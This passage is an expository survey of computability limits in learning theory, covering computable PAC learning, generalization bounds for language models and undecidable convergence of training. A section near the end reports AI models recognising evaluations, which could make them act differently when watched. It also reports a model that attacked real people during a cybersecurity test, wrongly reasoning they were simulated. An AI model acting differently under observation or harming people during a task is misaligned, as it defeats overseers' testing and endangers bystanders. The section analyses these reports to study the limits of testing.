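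The limit would matter most for a system that invented new classes and submitted them as unrestricted code, because no checker could correctly accept or reject all of them. A checker could instead accept only classes in a format that some theorem covers, such as networks of fixed size, but it would then reject some learnable classes.

On a real computer, a model whose parameters take up b bits can represent at most 2^b rules, so its VC dimension is at most b. The useful question is how large it is. An algorithm can always compute this when the set of inputs is also finite, but the calculation may take far too long. Caro cites another result by Schaefer, about classes described by a Boolean circuit, a compact network of logical operations. Computing the VC dimension from the circuit is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, and most computer scientists believe that such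 problems have no efficient algorithms.

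## What is lost when the learner must be an algorithm?

A proof that a class has finite VC dimension shows that some function learns it, but there may be no program that computes that function. In 2020 Agarwal and colleagues proposed computable PAC (CPAC) learning, which excludes learners that no program can compute. The inputs are whole numbers, or objects such as emails that a program can number. The learner must be a program that stops on every sample and outputs another program that labels every input. Valiant's original definition also required the learner to be fast, but CPAC learning sets no limit on running time.

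In response to the EMX result, Agarwal and colleagues proposed requiring learners to be computable. They argued that this would rule out independence results of the same type, and it does, because the models of ZFC that differ on the size of the continuum contain the same programs. It does not rule out results based on Gödel's theorems. For example, Caro describes a class that is learnable if ZFC is consistent, but in that case ZFC cannot prove that the class is learnable.

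### The halting class

Requiring the learner to be an algorithm also makes some classes impossible to learn properly, including the class that encodes the halting problem. In that class, the rule for program i labels 2i positive, and also 2i + 1 if program i stops on its own number. An algorithm that learned the class properly would return rules that reveal which programs stop, which no algorithm can determine.

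A class is listable if a program can list its rules. The halting class isn't listable, since writing down the rule for i requires knowing whether program i stops. But being listable is not enough. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor describe a listable version, which has a rule for each pair of numbers e and s such that program e stops within s steps. Each rule labels only 2e and 2s + 1 positive.

If some rule in a listable class fits every example, a program can find one by going through the list. Agarwal and colleagues proved that an algorithm can therefore learn any listable class of finite VC dimension, as long as one of its rules makes no errors. But PAC learning also covers data that no rule in the class fits perfectly, where the learner has to come close to the best rule in the class.

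Suppose every example is the number 2e labeled positive. If program e stops, some rule in the class makes no errors, so a proper learner given enough examples must return a rule that labels 2e positive. If program e never stops, the class has no such rule. The returned rule's label for 2e therefore shows whether program e stops. The number of examples needed for, say, ε = δ = 1/2 is the same for every e. If the learner were an algorithm, a program with that number built in could run the learner on that many examples and solve the halting problem.

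Both versions become learnable if the algorithm may return any rule with at most two positive points. For each number in the sample, the algorithm subtracts the count of negative labels from the count of positive ones. It then labels positive the two numbers with the largest differences, leaving out any number whose difference isn't above zero. No rule with at most two positive points makes fewer mistakes on the sample, and this larger class has VC dimension 2. With enough data, the learner's error therefore comes close to that of the best rule in the larger class, which is at least as good as the best rule in the halting class.

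Sterkenburg describes the uncomputable information as "blotted out" by the added rules. The learner doesn't need to know whether program i stops, because if 2i + 1 comes up often enough to matter, it will appear in the sample with its label.

### What an algorithm needs

Strong CPAC learning also requires a second algorithm, which computes how many examples are enough. Sterkenburg proved that a class has a proper strong CPAC learner exactly when its VC dimension is finite and it has a computable empirical risk minimiser. Such a minimiser is a program that takes any sample and returns a rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on it.

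One direction is standard, because the VC dimension gives a formula for the number of examples that such a program needs. For the other direction, suppose a strong proper learner exists, and take any sample of n labelled examples. Treat the sample as a distribution that gives each example probability 1/n, and ask for an error less than 1/n above the lowest possible. The second algorithm returns a sufficient number of examples, m. Now run the learner on every sequence of m examples drawn from the original n, and keep the output that makes the fewest mistakes on those n. At least one output has an error less than 1/n above the lowest possible, so the output we keep does too. Errors under this distribution are whole multiples of 1/n, so the output we keep achieves the minimum.

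The method is too slow to be practical. With ten examples and m = 100, it takes 10¹⁰⁰ runs. But Delle Rose and colleagues point out a useful consequence of it. If a proper algorithm has any computable bound on the number of examples it needs, however fast the bound grows, then another proper algorithm needs only a number polynomial in 1/ε.

Some classes cannot be learned by any algorithm, even one that may return rules outside the class. Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2021) asked in *Open Problem* whether a computable class of finite VC dimension could be unlearnable in this sense. Sterkenburg confirmed that a class they had suggested is. For each number s, the class contains a rule that labels x positive if program x, given its own number as input, stops within s steps. A program can list these rules. Increasing s can only add positive points, so the VC dimension is 1.

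Suppose an algorithm learned this class from m examples, with an error below 1/8 and a failure probability below 1/7. A program could then take any 2m numbers and find a labelling of them that no rule in the class produces. It would simulate the learner on each labelling of these numbers until it found one on which the learner fails. Such a labelling must exist because m examples reveal at most half of the labels. The learner succeeds on every labelling that the class produces, so the class does not produce this one.

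A standard result called the recursion theorem lets us write 2m programs that can refer to one another's numbers. Each program searches for the missing labelling of all 2m numbers. It then stops if that labelling marks its own number positive, and runs forever otherwise. For a large enough s, every one of these programs that ever stops does so within s steps. Rule s then produces the labelling that the class was supposed to lack, so no such algorithm exists.

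If a class has VC dimension d, then any d + 1 points have a labelling that no rule in the class produces. Delle Rose and colleagues call a function a k-witness if it returns such a labelling for any k + 1 points, and they define the effective VC dimension as the smallest k for which some program computes a k-witness. An algorithm that may output rules outside the class can learn the class if and only if its effective VC dimension is finite.

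Witnesses are often trivial to compute. For intervals, a program can take any three numbers and label the smallest and largest positive and the middle one negative. For the halting class, it can label all three positive without knowing which programs halt.

A computable k-witness lets us build a learner for the original class by enlarging that class. The enlarged class also contains every rule that has finitely many positive points and avoids the witness's labelling on each group of k + 1 points below its last positive point. Its VC dimension is at most k + 1. To find a rule with the fewest mistakes on a sample whose largest number is M, an algorithm needs to check only the finitely many added rules with no positive points above M. An algorithm can therefore learn the enlarged class properly, with a computable number of examples.

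Kattermann and Krapp (2025), in *Recursively Enumerably Representable Classes and Computable Versions of the Fundamental Theorem*, showed that the effective VC dimension can exceed the ordinary VC dimension by any amount. For example, a listable class can have VC dimension 1 and effective VC dimension 100. The two are equal for every class that has a strong proper learner, and they say most standard classes have one.

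### Success without a computable deadline

Sterkenburg left open whether every class with a proper learning algorithm also has one with a computable sample size. Delle Rose and colleagues constructed a class that has a proper learning algorithm but none with a computable sample size. They divided the even numbers into blocks, with k numbers in block k: {2}, {4, 6}, {8, 10, 12} and so on. For block k, the class has k rules, each labeling all but one of the block's numbers positive.

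The class also has rules that label a whole block positive, but only for blocks whose number is that of a program that stops. A program can list all these numbers in the order it finds them. If the a-th number on the list is k, the class contains a rule that labels every number in block k positive, along with the odd number 2a + 1. The VC dimension of the whole class is at most 3.

An algorithm can learn this class properly. Given m examples, it produces at least the first m entries of the list and compares the rules it has found so far. It may miss a rule for all of block k because k is not yet on the list. It can then use a rule that leaves out whichever number in block k is rarest in the sample, which adds mistakes on at most 1/k of the examples. Once the list contains every program numbered below 20 that ever stops, the extra error on the sample is at most 5%, and it shrinks to zero as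 m grows.

No proper algorithm for this class has a computable sample size. If one did, then by Sterkenburg's theorem there would be a computable empirical risk minimiser. Given a sample containing each number in block k once, marked positive, the minimiser would return a rule with no mistakes exactly when program k stops. It would therefore solve the halting problem.

For each ε and δ, some definite number of examples is enough, so the algorithm will succeed with enough data. But no general method can determine whether a given number of examples, such as a million, is enough. (Training can also converge without a computable rate.) If ZFC is consistent, then for any proper algorithm that learns this class, there is a level of accuracy beyond which no particular number of examples can be proved sufficient in ZFC. Otherwise a program could compute a sufficient number for any accuracy by searching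 ZFC's proofs for a number that is enough for that accuracy or a finer one. The result would always be correct, because a finite calculation can refute any false claim of this kind, and a consistent ZFC does not prove claims that can be refuted this way.

The problem disappears if the learner may return a rule from outside the class. Suppose we enlarge the class with rules that label a whole block positive, either alone or with any one odd number. The VC dimension is still at most 3, and an algorithm can find the best rule in the larger class for a sample without knowing which programs stop, so the usual number of examples is enough.

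Delle Rose and colleagues also found the exact condition for proper learning without a computable sample size, which completes the picture for two labels.

| Type of learner | Exact condition | Class that meets the condition above but not this one |
|---|---|---|
| Any function | Finite VC dimension | – |
| Algorithm | Computable witness | Programs that stop within s steps |
| Algorithm that returns a rule from the class | Finite VC dimension, and an algorithm in the class whose share of avoidable mistakes on the sample shrinks to zero as samples grow | Listable halting class |
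| The same, with a computable sample size | Finite VC dimension and a computable empirical risk minimiser | Blocks of even numbers |

### More labels, adversaries and online learning

*On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2025) extends the witness condition to tasks with more than two labels. The witness is now a program that receives k + 1 points, with two different labels for each, and chooses one label per point so that no rule in the class matches all the choices. For any finite set of labels, an algorithm can learn the class if and only if such a program exists for some k. The paper does not give an exact condition for infinitely many labels.

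In robust learning, an adversary may replace an input with a similar one, for example by slightly altering an image. A rule is correct on an input only if it gives the right label to every permitted replacement. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) shows that no algorithm can robustly learn some classes, even though an algorithm can learn them in the ordinary sense and some function can learn them robustly. This can happen even if a program can check which replacements are permitted. An input may have infinitely many replacements, so it may be impossible to compute whether a rule labels all of them correctly. Being able to compute this is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust learning algorithm to exist. For such an algorithm to exist, a computable dimension similar to the effective VC dimension must be finite, but a finite dimension doesn't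 guarantee that one exists.

In online learning, the Littlestone dimension is the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee. In *On Computable Online Learning* (2023), Hasrati and Ben-David found a class where this limit is one mistake, but no algorithm can guarantee any limit. In *Effective Littlestone Dimension* (2024), Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and Steifer tried to repair the theory with computable witnesses. Such a witness is necessary for an algorithm that can be run on any sequence of labels, but it isn't sufficient. It becomes sufficient if the learner knows in advance an upper bound on the numbers it will see, as it would in a system with a fixed input size.

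If some function can keep its mistakes on a listable class below a fixed limit, an algorithm can too. *Computable universal online learning* (Kalociński and Steifer, 2025) showed that this is no longer true if the learner only has to make finitely many mistakes, with no limit fixed in advance. The adversary can keep changing the rule that its labels fit, so over an infinite game the labels may follow a pattern that no program computes. An algorithm that eventually stopped making mistakes on this pattern could be used to compute it, so no such algorithm exists.

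### Do natural classes have learning algorithms?

The theorem of Akbari and Harrison-Trainor suggests that counterexamples like these have to be artificial, because an algorithm can learn every natural, listable class of finite VC dimension. Their exact definition of "natural" uses oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer every question of a certain kind, such as whether a given program stops, in one step. If a class H is defined by a program that lists its rules, giving every program access to an oracle x produces a new class, Hˣ.

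A natural class H must meet two conditions. The first, which is informal, is that for any oracle x, reasonable facts about H should also hold for Hˣ when "program" is read as "program with access to x". The second is that Hˣ and Hʸ must be the same class whenever x and y are equally powerful, meaning that a program with access to either one can compute the other.

Half-planes meet the second condition because programs can compute the same boundary lines with either of two equally powerful oracles. The halting class does not meet it, because two equally powerful oracles, x and y, can give different classes. For example, program 17 might stop when it has access to x and run forever when it has access to y.

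The formal theorem behind the result is about powerful oracles, and it provides a proper learner. For any sample of m examples, the fewest mistakes that a rule in Hˣ makes is a number from 0 to m, which may depend on x. A theorem by Donald Martin implies that this number is the same for every oracle x above a certain level of power. There are only countably many samples, so one oracle can store these numbers for all of them. A program with access to this oracle can act as an empirical risk minimiser by looking up the number for its sample, then going through the list of rules until it finds one that makes only that many mistakes.

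The step from powerful oracles back to ordinary programs is heuristic, as Akbari and Harrison-Trainor acknowledge. If no ordinary algorithm could learn H, one would expect the proof of this to still work when any oracle is added, which would contradict the theorem.

It also applies only to classes that have a version for each oracle, and they note that some natural problems do not. One is Hilbert's tenth problem, deciding whether a polynomial with integer coefficients equals zero for some choice of integers. No algorithm can do this in every case, but there is no obvious way to give a polynomial access to an oracle.

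The undecidable problem of whether a polynomial has an integer solution can be turned into a class like the listable halting class. For each polynomial and each of its integer solutions, one rule labels the polynomial and that solution positive and everything else negative. The class is listable and its VC dimension is at most 2, but no algorithm can learn it properly, because a proper learner's output on repeated copies of a polynomial marked positive would reveal whether the polynomial has a solution. The definition of this class doesn't mention programs or proofs, so the theorem does not show that every counterexample depends on an artificial coding of them. Still, it is hard to see why anyone would need to learn this class, and an improper algorithm can learn it in the same way as the halting class.

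The requirement that the class be listable seems less restrictive, since Kalociński and Steifer say that listable classes arguably include all those of practical relevance. When Akbari and Harrison-Trainor dropped it, they found a class that meets their precise condition and has VC dimension 1 but has no proper learning algorithm, however powerful the oracle. They also proved that a wide range of natural classes, listable or not, have improper learning algorithms. That proof uses analytic determinacy, an axiom about infinite games that goes beyond ZFC, although the framework was designed partly to avoid set theory.

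Even for listable natural classes, the theorem shows only that an algorithm exists. It sets no bound on how long the algorithm takes to search the list of rules.

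## Can a generalization bound for a trained model be unprovable?

For some hypothesis classes, a proper learning algorithm exists but no program can compute how many examples it needs. This affects guarantees made before training. Once a model has been trained, anyone can test it on new cases and use an elementary theorem to bound its failure rate.

### Testing one fixed model

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of cases, and we test it on n cases drawn independently from the same distribution. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1% or more and n is 3,000, this is at most 0.999^3000, or 4.97%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The 95% confidence means that, whatever the true failure rate is, the test leads to a false conclusion less than 5% of the time.

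At 95% confidence, n trials without a failure give a bound of about 3/n. A bound of one in a billion therefore needs about three billion trials, which would take 95 years at one per second. If some trials fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives

p ≤ (observed failure rate) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

with confidence 1 − δ. For 10,000 trials and 95% confidence, the added term is 1.2 percentage points.

The proof multiplies finitely many numbers, so it doesn't depend on the size of the continuum. It also holds regardless of how the model works or was trained, as long as the test cases played no part in producing the model.

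A claim about the exact failure rate can still be unprovable. Suppose input number n arrives with probability 2^(−n), for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and a program fails on input n exactly when the first n theorems of ZFC include a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program never fails on any input and its failure rate is zero, but ZFC cannot prove this. ZFC can prove that the rate is below one in a billion, because the first 30 inputs can be checked and all the later ones together have probability 2^(−30). More generally, whenever a program can calculate the distribution and recognise failures, a long enough finite calculation can prove that the failure rate is below any level strictly above its true value.

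### Using the training data again

Testing on the training examples is different because the model depends on them. A model that has memorised its training set makes no errors on it, however badly it does on other examples.

Even choosing between finished models makes the chosen model depend somewhat on the test cases. If a developer tests 1,000 versions on the same cases and keeps one that never fails, a bad version may have passed by luck. The chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the developer can allow each version a thousandth of the 5% risk of error. This raises the number of trials needed for a 0.1% bound from 3,000 to about 9,900. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, combines the union bound with Hoeffding's inequality in this way to prove bounds for any finite class.

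The shares of the risk need not be equal. Before seeing the data, choose a code that represents each possible model as a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. If the string for model h has C(h) bits, give h the share 2^(−C(h)) of the total risk δ. A standard fact about such codes, Kraft's inequality, says that these fractions add up to at most 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each model with its own share shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

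R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((C(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)),

where R(h) is the true error rate and R̂(h) is the error rate on m independent training examples. Because the bound holds for all models at once, it holds for whichever one training selects.

For a model with a description of one million bits, 100 million examples, and δ = 5%, the added term is √(693,150/200,000,000), or about 6 percentage points. If the model errs on 2% of its training examples, its true error rate is at most about 8%. With a billion bits and the same data, the added term would be 186 percentage points. The bound would still be true but vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

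### The shortest description is uncomputable

Shorter descriptions give better bounds, so the shortest program that prints the model h would give the best one. The length of that program is the model's Kolmogorov complexity, K(h), which no algorithm can compute for every h.

Suppose an algorithm could compute the complexity of any string. For any number k, we could then write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with complexity above k. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have k bits or fewer. The program contains little more than the algorithm and the number k, which takes up about log₂ k bits. For large k, the program is therefore shorter than k bits, yet it prints a string that no program of k bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

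Gregory Chaitin turned this argument into a limit on proof. If ZFC is consistent, there is a number L such that ZFC cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above L. All but finitely many strings have complexity above L, so infinitely many true statements of this form have no proof in ZFC. For a large enough model, nobody can therefore prove in ZFC that a compressed file is close to the shortest possible.

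The bound doesn't require such a proof. If a fixed program can rebuild the model from a file, the file's length C(h) gives a valid bound. A better compressor would only tighten it. If the million-bit model in the example had an undiscovered 250,000-bit description, the added term could have been 3 percentage points instead of 6, but the bound with the 6-point term would still be correct.

### Bounds for language models

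The main practical difficulty is making a description short enough. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. They studied training in which a program checks each answer, for instance by running tests on code the model has written. Their description covers only the changes this training makes to the original model.

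They first trained a "teacher" without restricting the size of the changes. They then trained a "student" copy of the original model to imitate the teacher while adjusting very few numbers. They rounded each of these numbers to one of five values, which takes about 2.3 bits. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible. The teacher's size doesn't count against the bound, because the formula depends only on the final model, not on how it was found.

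Zhu and colleagues applied the method to mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 438,908 and 2,544,390 problems in each area. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy and exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9–51%. Directly fine-tuning the same model with small added matrices, a common method, gave only vacuous bounds, even with the smallest matrices.

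Their formula adds a term, 2 ln C(h), for marking where the description ends. It also allows for random variation in the model's answers to the same question. With 64 answers per problem, this allowance multiplies the penalty for description length by 1.125. To save computation, they measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 training problems, which weakens the bound by another 2.2 percentage points.

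The guarantee assumes that the original model was fixed independently of the training problems. The proof would not apply as it stands if the model's earlier training included some of those problems, which is hard to rule out when they are public. The experiments also cover only models of up to four billion parameters, and Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

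Other recent bounds are much further from measured performance. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the count of parameters with a count of the internal features a model uses. For GPT-2 Small, an older language model, it bounds the average loss in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) at 14.84 bits. The measured loss was 7.37 bits, and random guessing would give 15.62. This means the model typically gave the correct token a chance of about 1 in 165, while the bound guarantees about 1 in 29,000 and guessing gives 1 in 50,257. For Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 6.43 measured and 17.97 for guessing. These figures are based on 200,000 calibration samples. With 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small was vacuous.

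A short prompt takes fewer bits to describe than a set of weights. If a developer searches for a good instruction to give a fixed model, the formula can treat the instruction as the hypothesis. When all prompts have codes of equal length, a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 312 bits, which adds 33 percentage points to the bound with 1,000 examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) obtains non-vacuous bounds by using better prior guesses about which prompts will work, which amounts to giving those prompts shorter codes. At three bits per token, for example, the added term would fall to 15 points.

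A fresh test set usually gives a tighter bound than any of these methods. With 4,096 new problems and one answer to each, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound within 1.9 percentage points of the measured accuracy, regardless of the model's size. But bounds from training data can help explain why a model generalizes, and they don't require setting any data aside.

### Hard to compute, or too weak to use

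Calculating a class's exact VC dimension can take far too long, as Schaefer's result about Boolean circuits indicates. The claim that the dimension is at least d nests three quantifiers: there is a set of d points such that, for every labelling of the set, some rule produces it. With 20-bit inputs, there are about 4 × 10⁵³ sets of ten points. But the search is finite, so the answer always has a proof, however long. A generalization bound needs only an upper limit on the dimension, which is often easy to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* derives a limit of order p log p for networks that have p parameters and units that output only a sign.

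These limits give vacuous bounds for modern networks because the networks have so many parameters. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that proofs based on uniform convergence might be unable to do better. Such proofs show that, for most samples, every rule in some set has nearly the same error on the sample as on the whole distribution. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) presents examples in which gradient descent, the usual training method, finds rules with a true error of at most ε, yet any uniform convergence bound on the gap between sample error and true error is at least 1 − ε.

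In these examples, the learned rule is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities that depend on the training sample S. One can construct a second sample S′ that looks just as typical as S but falls on the irregularities, so the rule gets every point in S′ wrong. Uniform convergence would have to cover S′ too, where the gap between the rule's sample error of 100% and its true error of at most ε is at least 1 − ε. Considering only the rules that training actually produces doesn't help, because this rule is one of them.

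The result limits one method of proof, uniform convergence, and the model's low error could still be measured on a test set. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes later results from 2020, by Negrea and colleagues and by Bartlett and colleagues, that use uniform convergence successfully in similar contexts, either by analysing a substitute for the trained model or by restricting the problem. Tight bounds are still rare, however. *Position* (2025), which argues that many measures of generalization are fragile, cites only four earlier works as exceptions.

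### No formula works for every model

Researchers have proposed many formulas for predicting a network's true error from its training data and weights. Jiang and colleagues (2020) examined more than a dozen and found none that was accurate in every setting. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no such formula can be accurate in every setting when the class of possible rules is rich enough compared with the data. If the class has VC dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples, any estimate that uses only the training set and the learned rule is sometimes wrong by at least about 1/8. This happens for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution considered in the paper.

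For example, suppose the class shatters d equally likely points and we draw d/2 examples, which leaves about 61% of the points unseen. One algorithm may happen to be biased toward the true rule and return it, with no error. Another may return the same rule from the same sample when the true rule is a different one that disagrees with it on half of the unseen points, so the error is about 30%. The formula gives the same estimate in both cases, so it must be off by at least 15 percentage points in one of them.

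Knowing the training algorithm helps in estimating a trained model's error, but not always enough. A parity rule labels an input by whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even, and any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. An algorithm that learns a parity rule from too little data may return the correct rule, which has no error, or a different one, which is wrong half the time. The safest estimate of its error is therefore 1/4, which is off by 1/4 in either case. Gastpar and colleagues proved that, for algorithms that learn a suitable subset of the parity rules, no estimate can reliably come closer than 1/4 to the true error. With similar rules and 11 labels instead of two, the limit is 0.45.

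*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler example. We observe n cases, each with 2^n + 1 yes-or-no features (over a million when n = 20). One feature is always "yes", while the others are independent coin flips. We select the feature with the most "yes" results and want to know how often it will be "yes" in future. The chance that exactly one coin-flip feature has also come up "yes" every time is about 37%. When that happens, no analysis of the n cases can tell the two features apart, so the selected feature's true rate is equally likely to be 100% or 50%. Ten new cases would nearly always settle which one we selected, because a coin-flip feature has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being "yes" in all ten.

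All these limits are ordinary theorems about finite sets of data. They rule out a formula that is accurate for every model and distribution, but a particular model may still have a good bound. Gastpar and colleagues point out that a validation set (data kept out of training) always provides one. They also conclude that formulas can be accurate under suitable assumptions about the algorithm or the data.

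Feldman and colleagues found such a formula for a model that combines an ordinary classifier with a list of memorised exceptions, as when a developer patches specific mistakes. The combined model makes no errors on its training data, so its training error is uninformative. Their estimate is the fraction of training examples that the ordinary classifier gets wrong and that occur only once in the data. With 120 of these among 10,000 examples, the estimated error is 1.2%. The number of mistakes seen only once suggests how many similar mistakes remain unseen. They proved that the estimate is accurate when the classifier comes from a class whose VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples.

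### Will future cases resemble the tests?

Every bound in this section assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the observed ones. If the distributions differ, but no set of cases differs in probability by more than τ between testing and use, the failure rate in use is at most the rate in testing plus τ. For example, if testing bounds the failure rate at 0.1% and τ is 1%, the bound in use is 1.1%. But no theorem gives the value of τ, which depends on who will use the system, what they will use it for, and whether anyone will look for inputs that make it fail.

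Without a limit on τ, the tests guarantee nothing. A program that works perfectly until a certain date could pass three billion trials before that date and fail on every case afterwards. This would not contradict the theorem about the trials, because one of the theorem's assumptions would be false. The trials must also be independent, since 3,000 small variations on ten questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate cases.

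New data can restore a bound after conditions change. Zhu and colleagues show that with labelled examples from the new distribution that weren't used to choose the model, only the Hoeffding term remains and the length of the model's description no longer matters. A developer can also sample test cases from actual use. This makes it more plausible that the test cases represent future use, though next month's users may still differ from this month's.

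AI models that can recognise tests give a more specific reason for doubt. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests that the institute, a government research body, ran on models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

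Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials without a failure but considers that it may be under evaluation in 96% of them. If this never happens in real use, and it affects the model's behaviour, only the other 120 trials are relevant. Zero failures in 120 trials bound the failure rate at about 2.5% instead of 0.1%. Restoring the 0.1% bound would take about 75,000 trials, and the relevant ones would still have to resemble real use in other ways.

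The 96% figure does not establish that any of this happened. The model could consider a possibility without believing it or acting differently because of it. The figure also comes from a single test, and there is no matching figure for ordinary use. If the model considered the possibility just as often in ordinary use, doing so would not distinguish tests from real cases.

Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 received a score meaning that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema argues that Anthropic published little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

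In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK institute, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Believing that it is in a test may therefore make a model behave worse, and the model may hold that belief when the consequences are real.

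## Can it be undecidable whether training converges?

Testing a finished model presupposes that training has ended. Each step of training usually changes the model's weights slightly to lower its loss, a measure of its errors on the training data. A guarantee about this process could address any of three questions: whether it converges, meaning that the weights or the loss approach some limit; whether an algorithm can compute that limit; and whether anyone can tell, at a given step, how near the limit is. These questions are separate because a process can provably converge even though no algorithm can compute its limit or how far away it is.

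### Convergence without a deadline

Ernst Specker published the standard example in 1949. Number the programs that take no input as 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t, run the first t programs for t steps each, and let sₜ be the sum of 2^(−(i+1)) over every program i that has stopped. If only programs 0 and 3 have stopped, the sum is 1/2 + 1/16 = 0.5625. If program 1 then stops, the sum rises to 0.8125. The sum never falls and can't exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so it converges to a limit s.

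Suppose an algorithm could take any positive distance and find a step t at which sₜ is within that distance of s. To learn whether program 20 ever stops, we could use the algorithm to find a step at which sₜ is less than 2^(−21) below s. If program 20 hasn't stopped by then, it never will, because stopping later would add 2^(−21) to the sum. The same method would work for every program and solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. No algorithm can compute the digits of s either, because comparing them with sₜ would show how far the sum still had to rise.

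A training run whose loss after t steps was 1 − sₜ would have the same properties. The loss would converge, but it might stay almost flat for a very long time before a large drop. Some number of steps is enough to bring the loss within any given distance of its limit, but no algorithm can compute that number for every distance. By the same argument as for uncomputable sample sizes, there is also a distance below which ZFC, if it is consistent, cannot prove for any particular step that the loss is that close to its limit.

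Whether a process converges at all can be undecidable too. For any program p, let a weight alternate between 0 and 1 until p stops, then stay fixed. The weight converges if and only if p stops, so no algorithm can tell, for every p, whether the weight converges.

### Being right without knowing it

E. Mark Gold described a similar situation in the 1960s, in a theory of language learning. The learner reads sentences of an unknown language one at a time and names a grammar after each. It succeeds "in the limit" if it makes finitely many wrong guesses and then keeps to a correct grammar. It doesn't have to know when this has happened. For instance, if the language has finitely many sentences, the learner can always guess that it consists of the sentences seen so far. This guess is right once the last new sentence has appeared, but the learner can't rule out that another will follow.

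Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, applied the idea to AI agents that learn from a teacher and must decide when they can do without it. A process can guess whether a program will ever stop by answering "no" at first and switching to "yes" if the program stops. Its answer for each program changes at most once and is always right in the end, but a procedure that could always tell when the answer was final would solve the halting problem. Therefore no procedure can tell when the answer is final for every guessing process that settles, even if each one changes its answer at most once. The result is about ordinary programs working on whole numbers, so greater numerical precision wouldn't help.

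Some learners can determine that they have finished learning. In one of Lu's examples, the unknown rule gives "yes" for a number if the sum of certain of its last three binary digits is odd, and "no" otherwise. The teacher answers "no" for 3 and "yes" for 5 and 6. Two rules fit these answers. One adds the last two digits, and the other uses only the third from last. They give different answers for 1, so asking the teacher about 1 leaves a single rule, which is correct for every whole number. The learner can then stop asking questions, but only because it had information in advance about which digits could matter. Lu proved that no algorithm can extract this kind of information from arbitrary code.

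### Learning in games

Training one model on one loss is supposed to reduce a single quantity. In a game, however, several learners adjust to one another, and what helps one may harm another. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network produces fake data while another tries to detect it.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, studied a standard learning rule called replicator dynamics. A player chooses action i with probability xᵢ, and a matrix A lists the payoff of each action against each other action. The probabilities change continuously according to

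dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx),

so an action becomes more likely when its payoff is above average. With a suitable matrix, these equations can imitate almost any smooth dynamical system as closely as one likes. One example in the paper reproduces the Lorenz system, a well-known model of chaos.

A year later, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) made the link to the halting problem in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*. They started with a flow on a 17-dimensional sphere that other mathematicians had built to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The flow's starting point encodes a program and its input, and the flow enters a particular region if and only if the program halts with a particular output. Andrade and colleagues extended the flow to the surrounding space, shifted it so that all its coordinates were positive, and translated it exactly into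 replicator dynamics. They calculate that the resulting game needs at most about 10¹⁷ actions, a bound they consider loose.

For this game, no algorithm can tell, for every starting point and region, whether learning will ever reach the region. Andrade and colleagues conclude that convergence to an equilibrium is also undecidable, because it is a special case of reaching a region. That doesn't follow from their theorem alone, because a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and the regions in their proof represent the outputs of programs, not equilibria.

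The proof also relies on continuous time and on exact real numbers, which let a single probability store unlimited data. Practical learners update in discrete steps. For discrete replicator dynamics, the paper's bound on the accumulated error grows exponentially with the number of steps. Andrade and colleagues could therefore only show that the discrete version simulates programs whose halting can be settled within a fixed number of steps, and they left the general case open.

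Whether training converges is decidable if the computer is deterministic, has b bits of memory and receives no outside input. It has at most 2^b possible states, so it must eventually repeat one, after which it either cycles forever or stays in one state. This is little help in practice, because even a small network has far too many possible states to run through.

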